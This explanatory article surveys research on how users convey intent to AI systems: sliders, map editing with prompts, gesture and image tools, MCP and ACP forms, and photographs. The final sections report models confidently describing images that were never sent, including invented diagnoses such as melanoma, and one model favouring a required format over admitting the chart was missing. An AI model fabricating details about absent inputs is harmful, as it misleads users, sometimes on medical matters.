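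Finding useful sliders may not require analysing activations. Eight other people compared DimSteer's labels with ones that GPT-5.6 Luna had simply proposed for the same prompts. They judged 81% of DimSteer's labels useful, against 84% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. DimSteer's labels were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%), but these people judged the labels without trying the sliders.

### What the numbers mean, and who can offer them

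Users can't tell what "professional" at 2.5 will look like without trying it. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants went to the maximum first, then judged the middle settings against it. The researchers suggest showing sample text at both ends of a slider. ChatGPT's style settings, which OpenAI introduced in December 2025 according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, have samples but not sliders. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to more, default or less. The sample of more enthusiastic advice begins "Nice—interview prep is one of those things that pays off fast". Three levels are too few for fine adjustments, but the samples let users see roughly what they will get.

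Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, offered finer control over fixed dimensions, such as budget to luxury. For each dimension, they used contrasting examples to compute a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the difference between the two ends inside the model. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it writes pushes the answer towards one end, and a slider from −100 to 100 sets the multiple. The same vector works with any prompt, but someone has to prepare it in advance, so Alice could not type "sarcastic" and immediately get a slider for it.

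Fourteen people tried ordinary prompting and three ways of setting the value: this slider, choosing between pairs of answers beforehand, and letting the system infer it from their reactions. None of the three differed significantly from prompting in satisfaction or perceived control. The steered chatbots' answers matched people's stated preferences better, although Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompting baseline was relatively weak. One participant worried that the slider's numbers would mean different things to the chatbot and the user, and thought comparing pairs of answers could avoid this problem.

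Steering vectors require access to a model's activations. Malleable Prompting needs only its probabilities, and He and colleagues note that their similar method can work with commercial models that return probabilities. But an outside developer might have to request them again for every token, under several versions of the prompt, which would probably be too slow for everyday use. Companies that run their own models don't have this problem. Other developers can still write a number into the prompt or use whatever settings the provider offers. For example, OpenAI lets developers set "verbosity" to low, medium or high, but warns that this is not a hard limit on length. If the text must fit a fixed space on the poster, the owner should give a word count.

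## Maps and pictures: editing directly instead of describing the change

A slider adjusts a quality of a whole text, but people editing a map or picture often want to change one thing they can see, such as the colour of a region or the position of a logo. They can adjust it themselves if the program has a control for it, or describe the change and let an assistant make it. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people who work with map data a program that allowed both. The participants made only 6.14% of their edits by typing a prompt.

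### How a click and a prompt produce the same edit

The program is a version of cartokit, a tool for making interactive maps. Users choose settings with menus, sliders and buttons, and cartokit writes the JavaScript code that draws the map. It turns every change of a setting into a structured edit, which names a layer (one set of data on the map), a setting and a new value. The finished code e is a starting version e₀ plus all the edits in order, from δ₁ to δₙ:

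e = (δₙ ∘ … ∘ δ₂ ∘ δ₁) e₀

Ziegler and colleagues added a box for prompts. A language model, GPT-5, reads the prompt and writes structured edits instead of code. In their example, a user asks to see the Democratic vote share by precinct on a layer called "Election 2024", in a political colour scheme. This might produce four edits:

| Order | Setting | New value | Basis in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
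| 1 | Type of layer | Choropleth (shades each area according to a number) | "by precinct" |
| 2 | Data column | pct_dem_lead | Democratic vote share |
| 3 | How to divide the numbers into colour bands | Equal intervals | None |
| 4 | Colours | Red to blue | "political" |

From then on, cartokit treats the edits like clicks. The user can undo them one by one, and the menus show the new settings. This is useful here because the user never said how to divide the numbers into colour bands. The model chose bands of equal width, but bands with equal numbers of precincts could make the same election look quite different. The column also seems, from its name, to hold the Democratic lead instead of the vote share. In a precinct the Democrats won by 55% to 40%, that would be 15 points instead of 55%. A user who notices this in the menu can choose another column, if the data has one.

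An unconstrained language model might name a column that doesn't exist. Constrained decoding prevents this by checking each token as the model writes. If a token can't lead to a valid edit, the model has to choose another. For example, a colour code consists of # and six characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F. After "#3A", the model can write 7 or C but not G. Other rules restrict the model to layers and columns in the user's data. If it can't find edits that fit the prompt, it returns a special "unknown" edit.

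These rules keep the edits valid, but a valid edit can still be wrong. One participant asked for shading by pct_dem_lead, and the model used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible, so the participant didn't notice.

### The experiment with three tools

Two-thirds of the participants were professional data journalists, and the rest were students and researchers. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers. The other half had little JavaScript experience, although many were expert mapmakers.

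Everyone used three tools, in varying order: the new version of cartokit, the ordinary version without prompts, and the web version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. With each tool, they had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post* and 10 minutes to make any map they liked from other data. The reproduction counted as finished when the code ran and the map had every feature on the researchers' checklist.

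| Reproducing a map | Direct editing and prompts | Direct editing only | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 7 min 11 s | 5 min 17 s | Over 30 min |
| Average workload rating (0 to 20, lower is easier) | 4.9 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

Adding prompts to cartokit did not make people faster. They may even have been slower, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

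Copilot did much worse, but that doesn't show that typing was the problem. Copilot had to write a whole program, and more than half the participants at some point got code that displayed nothing, whereas every edit in cartokit leads to a working map. A fairer test of typing would have included a version of cartokit with only the prompt box. Ziegler and colleagues say they were more interested in how people worked when they had a choice, and weren't trying to establish which approach is better.

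Coding agents have also improved since the sessions began in August 2025. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code running Opus 4.8. It finished two of the three maps without help and the third after two corrections from a researcher, taking about 7 to 21 minutes on each. But they also gave it the full task description and a screenshot of the finished map, which a journalist with only a rough idea of a map wouldn't have.

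### Why people used the controls

When both methods were available, 14 of the 18 participants started with the controls. One said that describing an edit they already knew how to make "felt like I'm adding layers of abstraction".

Ziegler and colleagues explain this as the difference between recalling and recognising. To write a prompt, the user has to come up with a description of the change, whereas with the controls, the user can look through the panel for one that might make the change. The panel also divides the work into steps. Most people chose the type of map and the data first, then adjusted colours and sizes.

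With Copilot, participants had to divide up the work themselves, but many asked for the whole map at once. Even a small request could undo earlier progress. One participant had a map of power plants with symbols sized by capacity, and asked Copilot to colour the symbols by category. The new code added the colours but removed the sizing.

The 6.14% figure is 181 of 2,946 edits, and those 181 came from 55 prompts. If each of the other edits took one action, prompts were about 2% of actions. But someone trying out several colours makes many edits that achieve little, so neither percentage measures how much the prompts contributed.

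The number was also lower because ten participants gave up on the prompt box after it failed, for example when the model timed out or returned "unknown". One said that after the first error, "I was like, 'Ok, not using that.'" Participants might well have used a faster and more reliable model more often.

### When people typed instead

People typed prompts mainly to avoid repetition. Setting the limits of the colour bands by hand took six to nine entries, so one participant asked for a new band every 10 percentage points from zero. Others styled one layer and then asked the model to make a second layer match. When one such request left three settings unmatched, the participant saw the difference on the map and fixed it with the controls.

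A few people typed because they were stuck. One wanted to colour power plants by energy source, but that column wasn't in the menu. The layer was set to show quantities, so cartokit had hidden every column that didn't contain numbers. The participant asked how to show the power source, and GPT-5 made the three necessary edits in the right order.

But participants who got stuck didn't always write a prompt. The participant who had the most trouble with the controls never typed one while reproducing the map, and explained, "I wasn't sure how to prompt it." So an assistant that waits for a request may fail to help some of the people who most need it.

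Using the controls also changed how people wrote prompts later. Ten participants who used cartokit first went on to organise their Copilot prompts around cartokit's settings. One asked for a choropleth map, named the data column and the colour, and added "Bin the colors along quintiles." They had picked up cartokit's vocabulary, much as Brennan's participants adopted the words of a database system.

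It is less clear that this improved their results. Of the four less experienced programmers who finished the map with Copilot, three had used cartokit first. But two-thirds of all participants had used cartokit first because of how the researchers varied the order, so three out of four is about what chance would produce.

The preference for controls may also be weaker among other users. All 18 participants had used mapping or drawing software that works by direct manipulation, while only 11 had used a language model for programming. The prompt box could also make only the edits that the controls could. Some participants asked it for calculations across several layers, and people would have had a better reason to use it if it could have done those.

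### Using a picture as the instruction

Every setting in cartokit has a name, so an expert could have described any of these edits. But users may not know a name for a painting style or the texture of a fabric. Several research tools let people copy such a quality from one picture to another.

Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, turn prompts into objects that the user can keep on the screen, move and reuse. They built four kinds for making images:

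- Fragments are cards that each show one aspect of a prompt, such as "style: illustration". The user can tap a card for alternatives or drag it onto another picture.
- A container shows four variations on a picture or prompt, such as the same bird in four styles.
- A lens is a frame that the user places over pictures. It fills in a scene around them, such as a forest around a bird, and redraws it when the user moves them.
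- A brush holds a prompt and applies it only where the user paints. The user can fill it by selecting part of a picture, a bit like picking up a colour.

Twelve people who used generative AI every week tried an ordinary chat and then the four tools. All twelve named two advantages over chat: they could choose which part of a picture to change, and they could work from an example. One liked copying a style "without having to find the accurate words". This is encouraging for requirements that are hard to put into words, but the researchers had asked everyone to name an advantage and a drawback of each tool, and they didn't measure whether the pictures came closer to what people wanted.

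Some participants preferred typing for certain tasks. One found it faster for getting exactly what they wanted, and another thought a new prompt might be better for major changes. The tools could also lose earlier versions of a picture, while a chat keeps them in order. Of 48 complaints, 28 concerned flaws in the prototypes and 20 applied to the general approach.

FusAIn, from the French research group ExSitu, uses pens in a similar way. ExSitu's *Creative Tools for Thought* explains that a designer can load a pen with an object, colour or texture from a picture and then draw with it. To give a plain chair the weave of a basket, for example, the designer would load the texture from a photograph of the basket and draw over the chair. The system then generates a new picture with that texture and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, Peng,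 Mackay and Koch (2026) argue that this suits designers better than writing a description and checking the result, because they can guide details as they draw. They base this argument on the tool's design and report no measurements.

These tools spare the user from finding words, but the system may still use words internally. When someone fills a brush in AI-Instruments, a language model describes the sample, and the description becomes the brush's prompt. *DesignPrompt*, about an earlier tool by Peng and colleagues, reports a study of 12 professional designers. Being able to combine images, colours and text encouraged them to explore, but the tool also converts their choices into a text prompt. If the shop owner sampled the blue from a photograph of the shop front, such a system might reduce it to "dusty blue". Cartokit can pass on the exact colour code because its structured edits have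 a place for one.

People can also draw on a picture to show what should change. *Exploring Visual Prompts* (Park, Eiband and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which seven professional designers compared typed prompts, annotations and scribbles on digital paper. In the study, text worked best for detailed descriptions and when designers wanted the AI to be more creative. The designers worried that the AI would misread their marks. An arrow from a logo to a corner could mean "move it there" or "point it that way", so a few words beside the arrow may help. The system in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) accepts text, pen marks or both for changes such as size, position and orientation.

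### Gestures on elastic bands, clay, magnets and sand

In *ImaginationVellum*, a drawing tool from Microsoft, the arrangement of items on a canvas acts as the prompt, including how close together they are (Marquardt, Roseway and colleagues, 2025). In *MaterialVellum*, which Microsoft researchers presented in November 2026, people handle pictures of familiar materials on a large touchscreen, and the tool uses their gestures as constraints on what the AI generates (Li, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026).

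Most of the examples come from planning a neighbourhood. The user stretches an elastic band to mark out a zone, and the screen shows how much of the land it covers. If the zone gets too big, the band snaps back to the permitted size. Buildings behave like clay. Pinching them makes those in one area taller and those elsewhere lower, so the total volume stays the same. Magnets stand for land uses. A park attracts a shopping mall and repels a factory.

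For posters, the user piles up sand where each element should go and says aloud which pile is the title, the main image or the logo. A larger pile makes that element larger, and a denser one makes text bolder or a picture more opaque.

Ten people, mostly with little design experience, planned three neighbourhoods and made a concert poster. Only one needed a reminder of the gestures after the introduction. The magnets got the best ratings, probably because attraction and repulsion are easy to understand. Opinions on clay and sand varied more. One participant pointed out that in real life people push clay or sand around with the whole hand instead of pinching it.

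The materials could also teach people requirements they hadn't known about. One participant learned from the magnets that parks and shopping malls go well together. Another felt able to "design correctly" without knowing anything about urban planning. But the magnets encode only the researchers' rules for four land uses, and a beginner can't tell whether a rule is sound.

Several participants wanted more precision. One found sand too abstract for text, which has a font size, weight and line spacing to set. Li and colleagues accept that gestures like these are "inherently imprecise for specifying exact values" and suggest using them for early ideas before switching to text or drawing. The shop owner could use sand to show roughly where the logo should go, but not to place it 12 mm from the edge.

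Imprecise gestures were only part of the problem. One participant drew zones of a specific shape and was frustrated when the system replaced them with a standard template that only resembled them. An assistant that accepts sketches should therefore say which parts it will follow. For instance, it could tell the owner that it will keep the logo's position but not its exact outline.

All ten participants strongly agreed that they had enjoyed the activity and would do it again. Li and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect the novelty of the tool or a wish to please the researchers. They didn't compare the tool with typed prompts or ordinary drawing tools, so the study doesn't show that it led to better designs.

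### When an assistant should hand over the controls

An assistant can often tell from a request that the user would do better to edit something directly. Suppose the owner types "move the logo a bit to the left" and then "not that far". If the product has a canvas, the assistant should let the owner drag the logo instead of continuing to guess distances. The same applies when someone corrects a colour twice or writes "about here". If the owner then wants the logo in the same place on twelve other posters, the assistant should do the copying, since cartokit's users most wanted to hand over repetitive work.

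In these studies, the controls were on the screen from the start, so the researchers did not test how well an assistant can judge when to offer them. An assistant could offer them too late, after the user has given up, or so often that they get in the way. A small offer beside the result, such as "you can also drag it", would probably be enough, and the user could ignore it.

The assistant should also show its own changes as settings that the user can adjust. If it moves the logo 5 mm and displays that number beside a drag handle, the user can correct the position without writing another prompt. This works only if the product keeps the logo as a separate object. If the assistant can only regenerate the whole poster, it should ask for a marked-up copy or a measurement instead of offering a control that doesn't exist.

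## Forms that agents send to users

When an assistant needs a date, a number or a choice from a short list, it can send the user a form instead of asking in a sentence. AI applications now have a common format for these forms, so one company's tool can show forms to users of another company's assistant.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. For example, a hotel company can publish a booking tool once, and any assistant that supports MCP can use it. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP's "elicitation" feature lets a tool pause a job to request values of particular types from the user.

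### One hotel booking

Suppose the shop owner types "book me a hotel in Leeds for the trade fair". The assistant's application, known as the client, calls the booking tool on the hotel company's server and passes on the city. The server also needs an arrival date, a number of nights and a room type, so it returns a request for input instead of a booking. The request contains a message explaining what the server needs and a schema, which lists the fields and the values each one accepts:

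```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "arrival": {
      "type": "string", "format": "date", "title": "Arrival date"
    },
    "nights": {
      "type": "integer", "title": "Nights",
      "minimum": 1, "maximum": 14, "default": 2
    },
    "room": {
      "type": "string", "title": "Room type",
      "enum": ["Single", "Double", "Twin"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["arrival", "nights", "room"]
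}
```

The client builds a form from this. MCP doesn't prescribe how the form looks, but a calendar, a number box and a menu would be natural choices. The number box should start at 2 because the schema gives that as the default, so the form makes a guess and asks about it at the same time. If the owner enters 20 nights, the client can reject the number immediately. Once the owner has checked the answers and pressed "Submit", the client calls the booking tool again with this reply attached:

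```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": { "arrival": "2027-03-12", "nights": 2, "room": "Double" }
}
```

The server should check the values again before it books the room. It can also receive two other replies. "Decline" means the owner explicitly refused, for instance by clicking "No", and the server might then offer an alternative. "Cancel" means the owner closed the form without choosing, or the form failed to load, so the server might try again later.

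These checks catch only some mistakes. The form would accept 12 March 2020 because it is a valid date, so the server has to check whether the date has passed. The limits on one field also can't depend on another field. A form that asked for arrival and departure dates could not stop the owner from entering a departure date before the arrival date, which is a good reason to ask for the number of nights instead.

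### The rules since July 2026

The Model Context Protocol restricts forms to four types of field: text, numbers, yes/no values, and choice lists that let the user pick one option or several. A text field can require an email address, a web address, a date, or a date with a time. Fields can't contain other fields. The protocol sets these limits because every client has to be able to turn any permitted schema into a usable form. The client must also show which server sent the form, so that the owner knows the questions come from the hotel company.

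A server must not use a form to ask for passwords, access keys or payment details, because whatever the owner types into a form passes through the client and could end up in a log or in the text the language model reads. To take a card payment, the server has to send the address of a secure web page. The client must show the full address and get the owner's consent before opening it, and the card number then goes straight to the server. An "accept" response here means only that the owner agreed to open the page, so the server still has to find out whether they paid. The server must also verify that the person who opens the page is the one whose assistant made the request. Otherwise, an attacker could start a request, send the link to someone else, and gain access to that person's account.

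The July 2026 revision changed how a paused call resumes. In earlier versions, the server sent its question over a connection that had to stay open until the user answered. Now the server ends the call with a result marked "input_required", and the client makes a new call once it has the answers. The server can attach a string recording its progress, which the client must return unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to assume an attacker may have altered this string. If it contained a price of £90 a night, for example, a dishonest client could change the price to £9, so the server has to protect the string and reject any altered copy. If the client returns the form without the room type, the server should ask for it again instead of reporting an error.

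The new arrangement makes forms practical for more companies. Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes the head of product at Supabase, which runs databases for developers, as saying that its MCP server could not easily ask questions before because it keeps no record between calls. Supabase now plans to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. Forms suit these confirmations because users only need to answer yes or no.

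Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server ask the user for input only while it is handling a call from the client, so a user "is never prompted out of nowhere".

### The same form for an agent's own questions

In MCP, the form comes from a tool. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects coding agents to the editors and other programs where people use them, lets the agent itself send a form. Agent Client Protocol (2026) declared the feature stable on 24 July 2026, four days before the MCP revision came out.

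The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) adopted MCP's field types, its three replies and its rule on credentials, with small additions. Its designers expected that editors would have to support MCP's forms anyway, so copying them would save work and give users only one kind of form to learn. The main difference is that ACP keeps a connection open, so the agent can send its question directly and do other work while it waits. The agent can also pass on a question from an MCP tool. If the user's program can't open web pages, ACP forbids the agent to ask for a password in a form instead. The agent has to find another safe way or give up.

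### Who writes the question

The developer of the booking tool writes its schema in advance, and the tool's code determines when to send it. The tool therefore doesn't depend on the model to detect that the arrival date is missing, which is useful because models often fail to ask when a request leaves something out.

A form for missing details works only if the model doesn't make those details up. If the tool lets the model supply the number of nights and the model guesses 1, the server receives a complete request and doesn't send the form. A developer could prevent this by accepting such details only from the form.

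Several coding agents have question tools that let the model write both the question and the options. Anthropic offers developers who build on Claude a tool called AskUserQuestion, which lets Claude ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Developers choose how to display the questions, such as in a terminal, a web form or a phone dialog, but can't add their own. Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool* describes a similar tool in Google's command-line agent that also allows yes/no questions and open text. According to Rao's *Feat*, a note on a code change for OpenAI's Codex, the model can ask up to three questions while working, but should prefer one unless several independent decisions are holding it up.

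A model can tailor its question to the task. It might read a project, find two databases that would both work, and ask which one the user wants. No tool developer could have prepared that question in advance. But the model can also offer poor options or fail to ask. The hotel company knows which rooms it has, so its list is more reliable than one the model writes.

### What fits in a form

A form works best when the user has left out a detail that has an exact answer. If a user types "the 12th for two nights", that could mean any month, and the model might misread it, whereas a form gives the server a complete date. The decline button also shows users that they may refuse, which is less obvious when an assistant asks for a phone number in the middle of a friendly conversation.

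Forms are much worse at conveying the blue of the shop front. One example in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* is a list of colours in which the user sees the word "Red" and the server receives the code #FF0000. The code is precise, but the owner still has to choose by name because there is no colour picker field. Claude's question tool comes closer. A developer can switch on previews that show a small mock-up beside each option, so Claude could show the owner four blues to choose from.

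Users can give a position in these forms only as numbers. Someone placing a logo could enter 12 in a field labelled "Distance from the left edge (mm)", but could not point to where the logo looks right. The forms also have no field for sound, so someone who wants a door chime like the one in their old shop could at most paste a link to a recording. A tool that needs this kind of input has to show its own interface with a canvas or a recorder. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate extension for interactive interfaces, called MCP Apps.

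The designer of a form also has to foresee the answers. Suppose the owner is bringing a baby and needs a cot, but the hotel's form has no field for that. If the owner declines the form, the reply normally contains no reason, so the server can't distinguish a parent who needs a cot from someone who has changed their mind. An optional text field for other requests would easily solve this. Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" option that accepts typed answers, and LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, part of a toolkit for building agents, states that every multiple-choice question includes one.

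### Forms compared with free text

Two groups of experiments have compared structured input with ordinary prompts, but neither measured whether forms sent through MCP or ACP improve results. The case for those forms therefore depends on their design and on the results for other kinds of structured input.

In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) had 24 product managers and interface designers from one software company try two AI tools for designing apps. Google's Stitch starts from a free-text prompt and quickly produces polished screens. MindSpan, which the researchers built, starts from a form with required fields for the context, the user, the user's goal and the tasks. It then offers a range of design choices and draws rough sketches. Each participant spent 20 minutes with each tool, designing a stress-management app with one and a planner for family weekends with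 the other.

Participants rated the two ways of giving input on four questions, and none of the differences was significant. Free text had the higher median for making it easy to supply details (5.5 against 4 out of 7), while the form had the higher median for drawing attention to things people might have missed (5 against 4). Afterwards, 19 of the 24 said they preferred to start with free text, and ten described having trouble getting started with the form or not being ready for it. Some had ideas that "don't fit any of those boxes". Others valued the effort the form required, including one who had not distinguished tasks from goals before and said that "having this structure forces me to think at a more granular level".

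Filling in the form took 5.9 minutes on average, about a third of a typical session with MindSpan. Chen and colleagues give no matching figure for Stitch, whose users rewrote their prompts several times, so the form may have added less time than it seems. The tools also differed in much more than their input, and one was a commercial product while the other was a prototype. The disappointing sketches could have affected people's opinion of the form. Nobody assessed whether the finished designs were better.

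MindSpan's form is also harder to fill in than the hotel's. People must describe a goal they may still be working out, before they have seen anything, while the hotel's form requires a date they probably know. Many participants suggested starting with free text and adding structure later. Chen and colleagues didn't test that order, but MCP uses it. The owner types a request first, and the form then covers only what is missing.

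The other experiments tested structured prompts without giving users a form to complete. Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, divided requests into eight parts: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Three models each received 60 tasks in Chinese in three versions: a short request, the eight parts as computer-readable data, and the eight parts rewritten as prose. A language model then scored each of the 540 resulting texts from 1 to 5 on how well it served the user's likely purpose.

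| Average score | Short request | Eight parts, as prose |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 4.34 | 4.61 |
| Business analysis | 3.82 | 4.50 |
| Technical explanation | 4.42 | 4.78 |
| Travel guides and plans | 4.80 | 4.53 |

The extra detail helped most with business analysis, where "analyse the online education market" could call for a page or a book, but it lowered the scores for travel. According to Peng, most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want much the same thing, so the extra requirements mainly gave the models more to get wrong.

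The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the three models tested, and it gave its own texts almost perfect scores. Excluding those scores widened the overall gap, to 4.05 against 4.41, so this bias doesn't explain the result. Peng also surveyed 20 users of a website that writes such prompts. They recalled needing 3.3 follow-up messages before they used the method and 1.1 afterwards, but these figures rely on memory and come from people who had chosen to use the site. Peng is affiliated with the company behind the website.

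In *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), Peng extended the experiment to English and Japanese, for a total of 2,160 texts. The advantage did not carry over to English, where short requests scored 4.49 and the eight-part prose scored 4.23. In Chinese, the structured prompts scored higher again, but the averages match the first study's to three decimal places, so they appear to be the same data and not a second confirmation. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) compared three templates with different parts. The choice of template made little difference on that scale, since all three scored close to the maximum, at 4.93 to 4.98, against 4.46 for simple prompts.

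A more serious problem is that none of these scores came from a user who knew what they wanted. The judge guessed the user's purpose when the request was short, and compared the text with the eight parts when the request was structured. In the follow-up study, a language model expanded some short requests into all eight parts by itself, and the results scored about as well as those from the hand-written versions. The model had learned nothing more about the user, though Peng presents this result as good news for people who don't want to fill everything in. If the model decided that a travel guide was for young professionals, a guide for young professionals would score well even if the person asking was seventy.

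The hotel's form avoids this problem if the owner reads it. The default of two nights is a guess too, and an owner who presses "Submit" without looking has accepted it in the same way. If a mistake in a detail would cause serious problems, the developer should probably leave that field empty.

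## Photographs that do not show what the user meant

A photograph can convey things that a form has no field for. The shop owner who can't describe the blue could photograph the shop front instead. But a photograph taken at dusk would show a greyer blue, and an owner who knows the real colour well might send it without looking closely. The assistant has nothing to compare it with, so the wrong blue could be printed.

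Blur and glare are easier for an assistant to detect. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has an example of each.

### A pill bottle and a printed page

A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the assistant to say that it can't quite read the label and ask for the name of the medication. Another user holds a printed page up to the camera and asks for help with a paragraph, but glare hides the text. The assistant should mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud.

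OpenAI rejects two other replies about the pill: "I can't answer that" and a confident statement that it looks like ibuprofen. It gives no reasons there, but it labels the same faults in an example about a blurry video of a dog, where one reply is a "Refusal without specific guidance" and another guesses without mentioning the video quality. After a bare refusal, the user can't tell whether the photograph is blurry or the assistant doesn't discuss medicines, so they may give up when a second photograph would have solved the problem. A confident guess is worse, because the user has no reason to suspect that the assistant couldn't read the label.

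Suppose a correct explanation of the pill does the user 10 units of good and a wrong one does 200 units of harm, because someone might take the wrong drug. A guess is then better than saying nothing only if it is right more than 200/210, or about 95%, of the time. OpenAI's general ranking of answers also places giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even a hedged one. Asking for the pill's name is better still, if the user can give it.

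Both recommended replies offer the user another way to give the information, which works because a drug's name and the words on a page are easy to type or say. This would not work for the shop's blue, so it would be better to ask for another photograph, taken in daylight with a sheet of white paper in the picture so that the assistant can correct for the light.

A poor picture doesn't always matter. If a user with a blurry video feed asks for a good Italian restaurant nearby, OpenAI wants the assistant to recommend restaurants without mentioning the video.

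### Questions about pictures that aren't there

Removing the picture is a simple way to test whether a model admits that it can't see something. OpenAI did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often models answered as if the charts were there. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports a rate of 87% for the older model o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task.

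The improvement did not last. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported these results for the next two versions:

| Answered without the chart | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules on the form of the answer | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |

A strict rule such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to mention that the chart is missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 had prioritized the required format over reporting the missing chart. That explains only part of the change, since the rate also rose by 20 percentage points under lenient rules.

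The Model Spec lets an assistant break a required format when following it would violate a higher-ranking rule. OpenAI's example is a yes/no question about a private person's phone number. It is less clear whether inventing an integer for a missing image would violate such a rule. A developer can avoid the conflict by reserving a value, such as −1, for that case.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of questions, in 20 categories from medicine to everyday pictures. Each question referred to an image, but the models received no image and no hint that it was missing. Models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmarks, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

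The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, it often reported urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. So a user whose photograph of a mole failed to upload might have been told it was melanoma.

CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports a much lower rate in another test. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini gave about 11,700 responses to questions about missing X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. They declined about 82% of the time because there was no image, and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap between the two studies, since added instructions changed the results so much in "Mirage".

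Users can't tell from an assistant's accuracy whether it is using their pictures. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, and four leading models still kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. The questions often contain enough clues for a good guess, and the models' descriptions of absent images read just like their descriptions of real ones.

### What 2026 models overlook

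OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, among others, so the 2025 figures are mainly of historical interest. Results for newer models are mixed. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions about scenes. Three open models never declined to answer. Gemma-4-31B, Google's open model, declined all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 that involved counting. Perhaps the model gives a number because a question like "How many chairs are there?" calls for one, much as GPT-5.2 did when the prompt required an integer.

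*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave empty replies to 79% of questions without an image. Empty replies wouldn't help a user, and the 79% doesn't measure how often the model recognised that the image was missing, because it also gave empty replies to 38% of questions with an image, probably due to a limit on output length.

A picture that arrives without the important part is closer to the pill bottle. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used 452 photographs from which an essential part of an object had gone, as if someone had erased the spout from a teapot. Nine models had to judge whether the part was visible. With the original photographs, they were right 94 to 99.8% of the time. With the edited ones, they noticed the absence only about half the time on average:

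| Model | Noticed the missing part |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro (lowest of the nine) | 39.6% |

All nine models missed the absence in 73 of the photographs. Teapots without spouts are rare, so these rates don't predict how often an assistant misreads an ordinary snapshot. But they suggest that models of 2026 still tend to report what a picture would normally contain. That would be dangerous with a medicine label, because the dose on the bottle may differ from the usual one.

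### Blind users and pictures they cannot check

A sighted user can look at the bottle and see that the assistant is wrong, but the 11 blind participants in *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) often could not. Four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, which usually means having some sight. They used Be My AI, a phone feature that describes a photograph and then answers questions about it. After a lab session with five practice tasks, they used it in daily life for ten days and were then interviewed. The researchers collected 418 interactions, 363 of them from daily life.

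In the lab, the researchers taught participants five ways to steer the replies. Participants also came up with their own, such as breaking a task into steps.

| Technique | Who tried it in the lab | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a reply was helpful | 10 | 6 made limited use of it |
| Asking for more or less detail | 6 | 6 used it, mostly to get shorter answers |
| Stating a goal, such as a low-carb diet | 9 | 8 said they liked it |
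| Giving reasons for a request | 5 | Little use |
| Describing what an object looks like | 10 | In 6.6% of daily interactions |
| Breaking a task into steps (not taught) | 3 | 9 used it, and 8 preferred it |

Mostly, though, people just asked questions. The clearest drop was in describing an object's appearance, which ten participants had expected to find useful. To do this, users must know what the object looks like, and one participant was unsure even about their own keychain and found it hard to describe.

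When a photograph missed its subject, better wording could not make up for it. One participant wanted the instructions for a razor, took three photographs of the box without capturing the right part, and gave up. Another photographed bottles from many angles and distances and asked Be My AI how to improve the picture, but "still wasn't able to get a clear picture". Be My AI also described positions relative to the photograph, such as "top left of the image", which is little use to someone who can't see it. Some participants wanted directions relative to their own hand instead.

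The app's design made such failures harder to flag. Users could not send a question with their first photograph, so Be My AI described whatever was in it before they could say what they needed. It could not point out that the razor's instructions were out of view, because nobody had asked for them yet. A user looking for a TV remote had to listen to a description of everything else, and said it would have helped to hear just "we don't see the remote".

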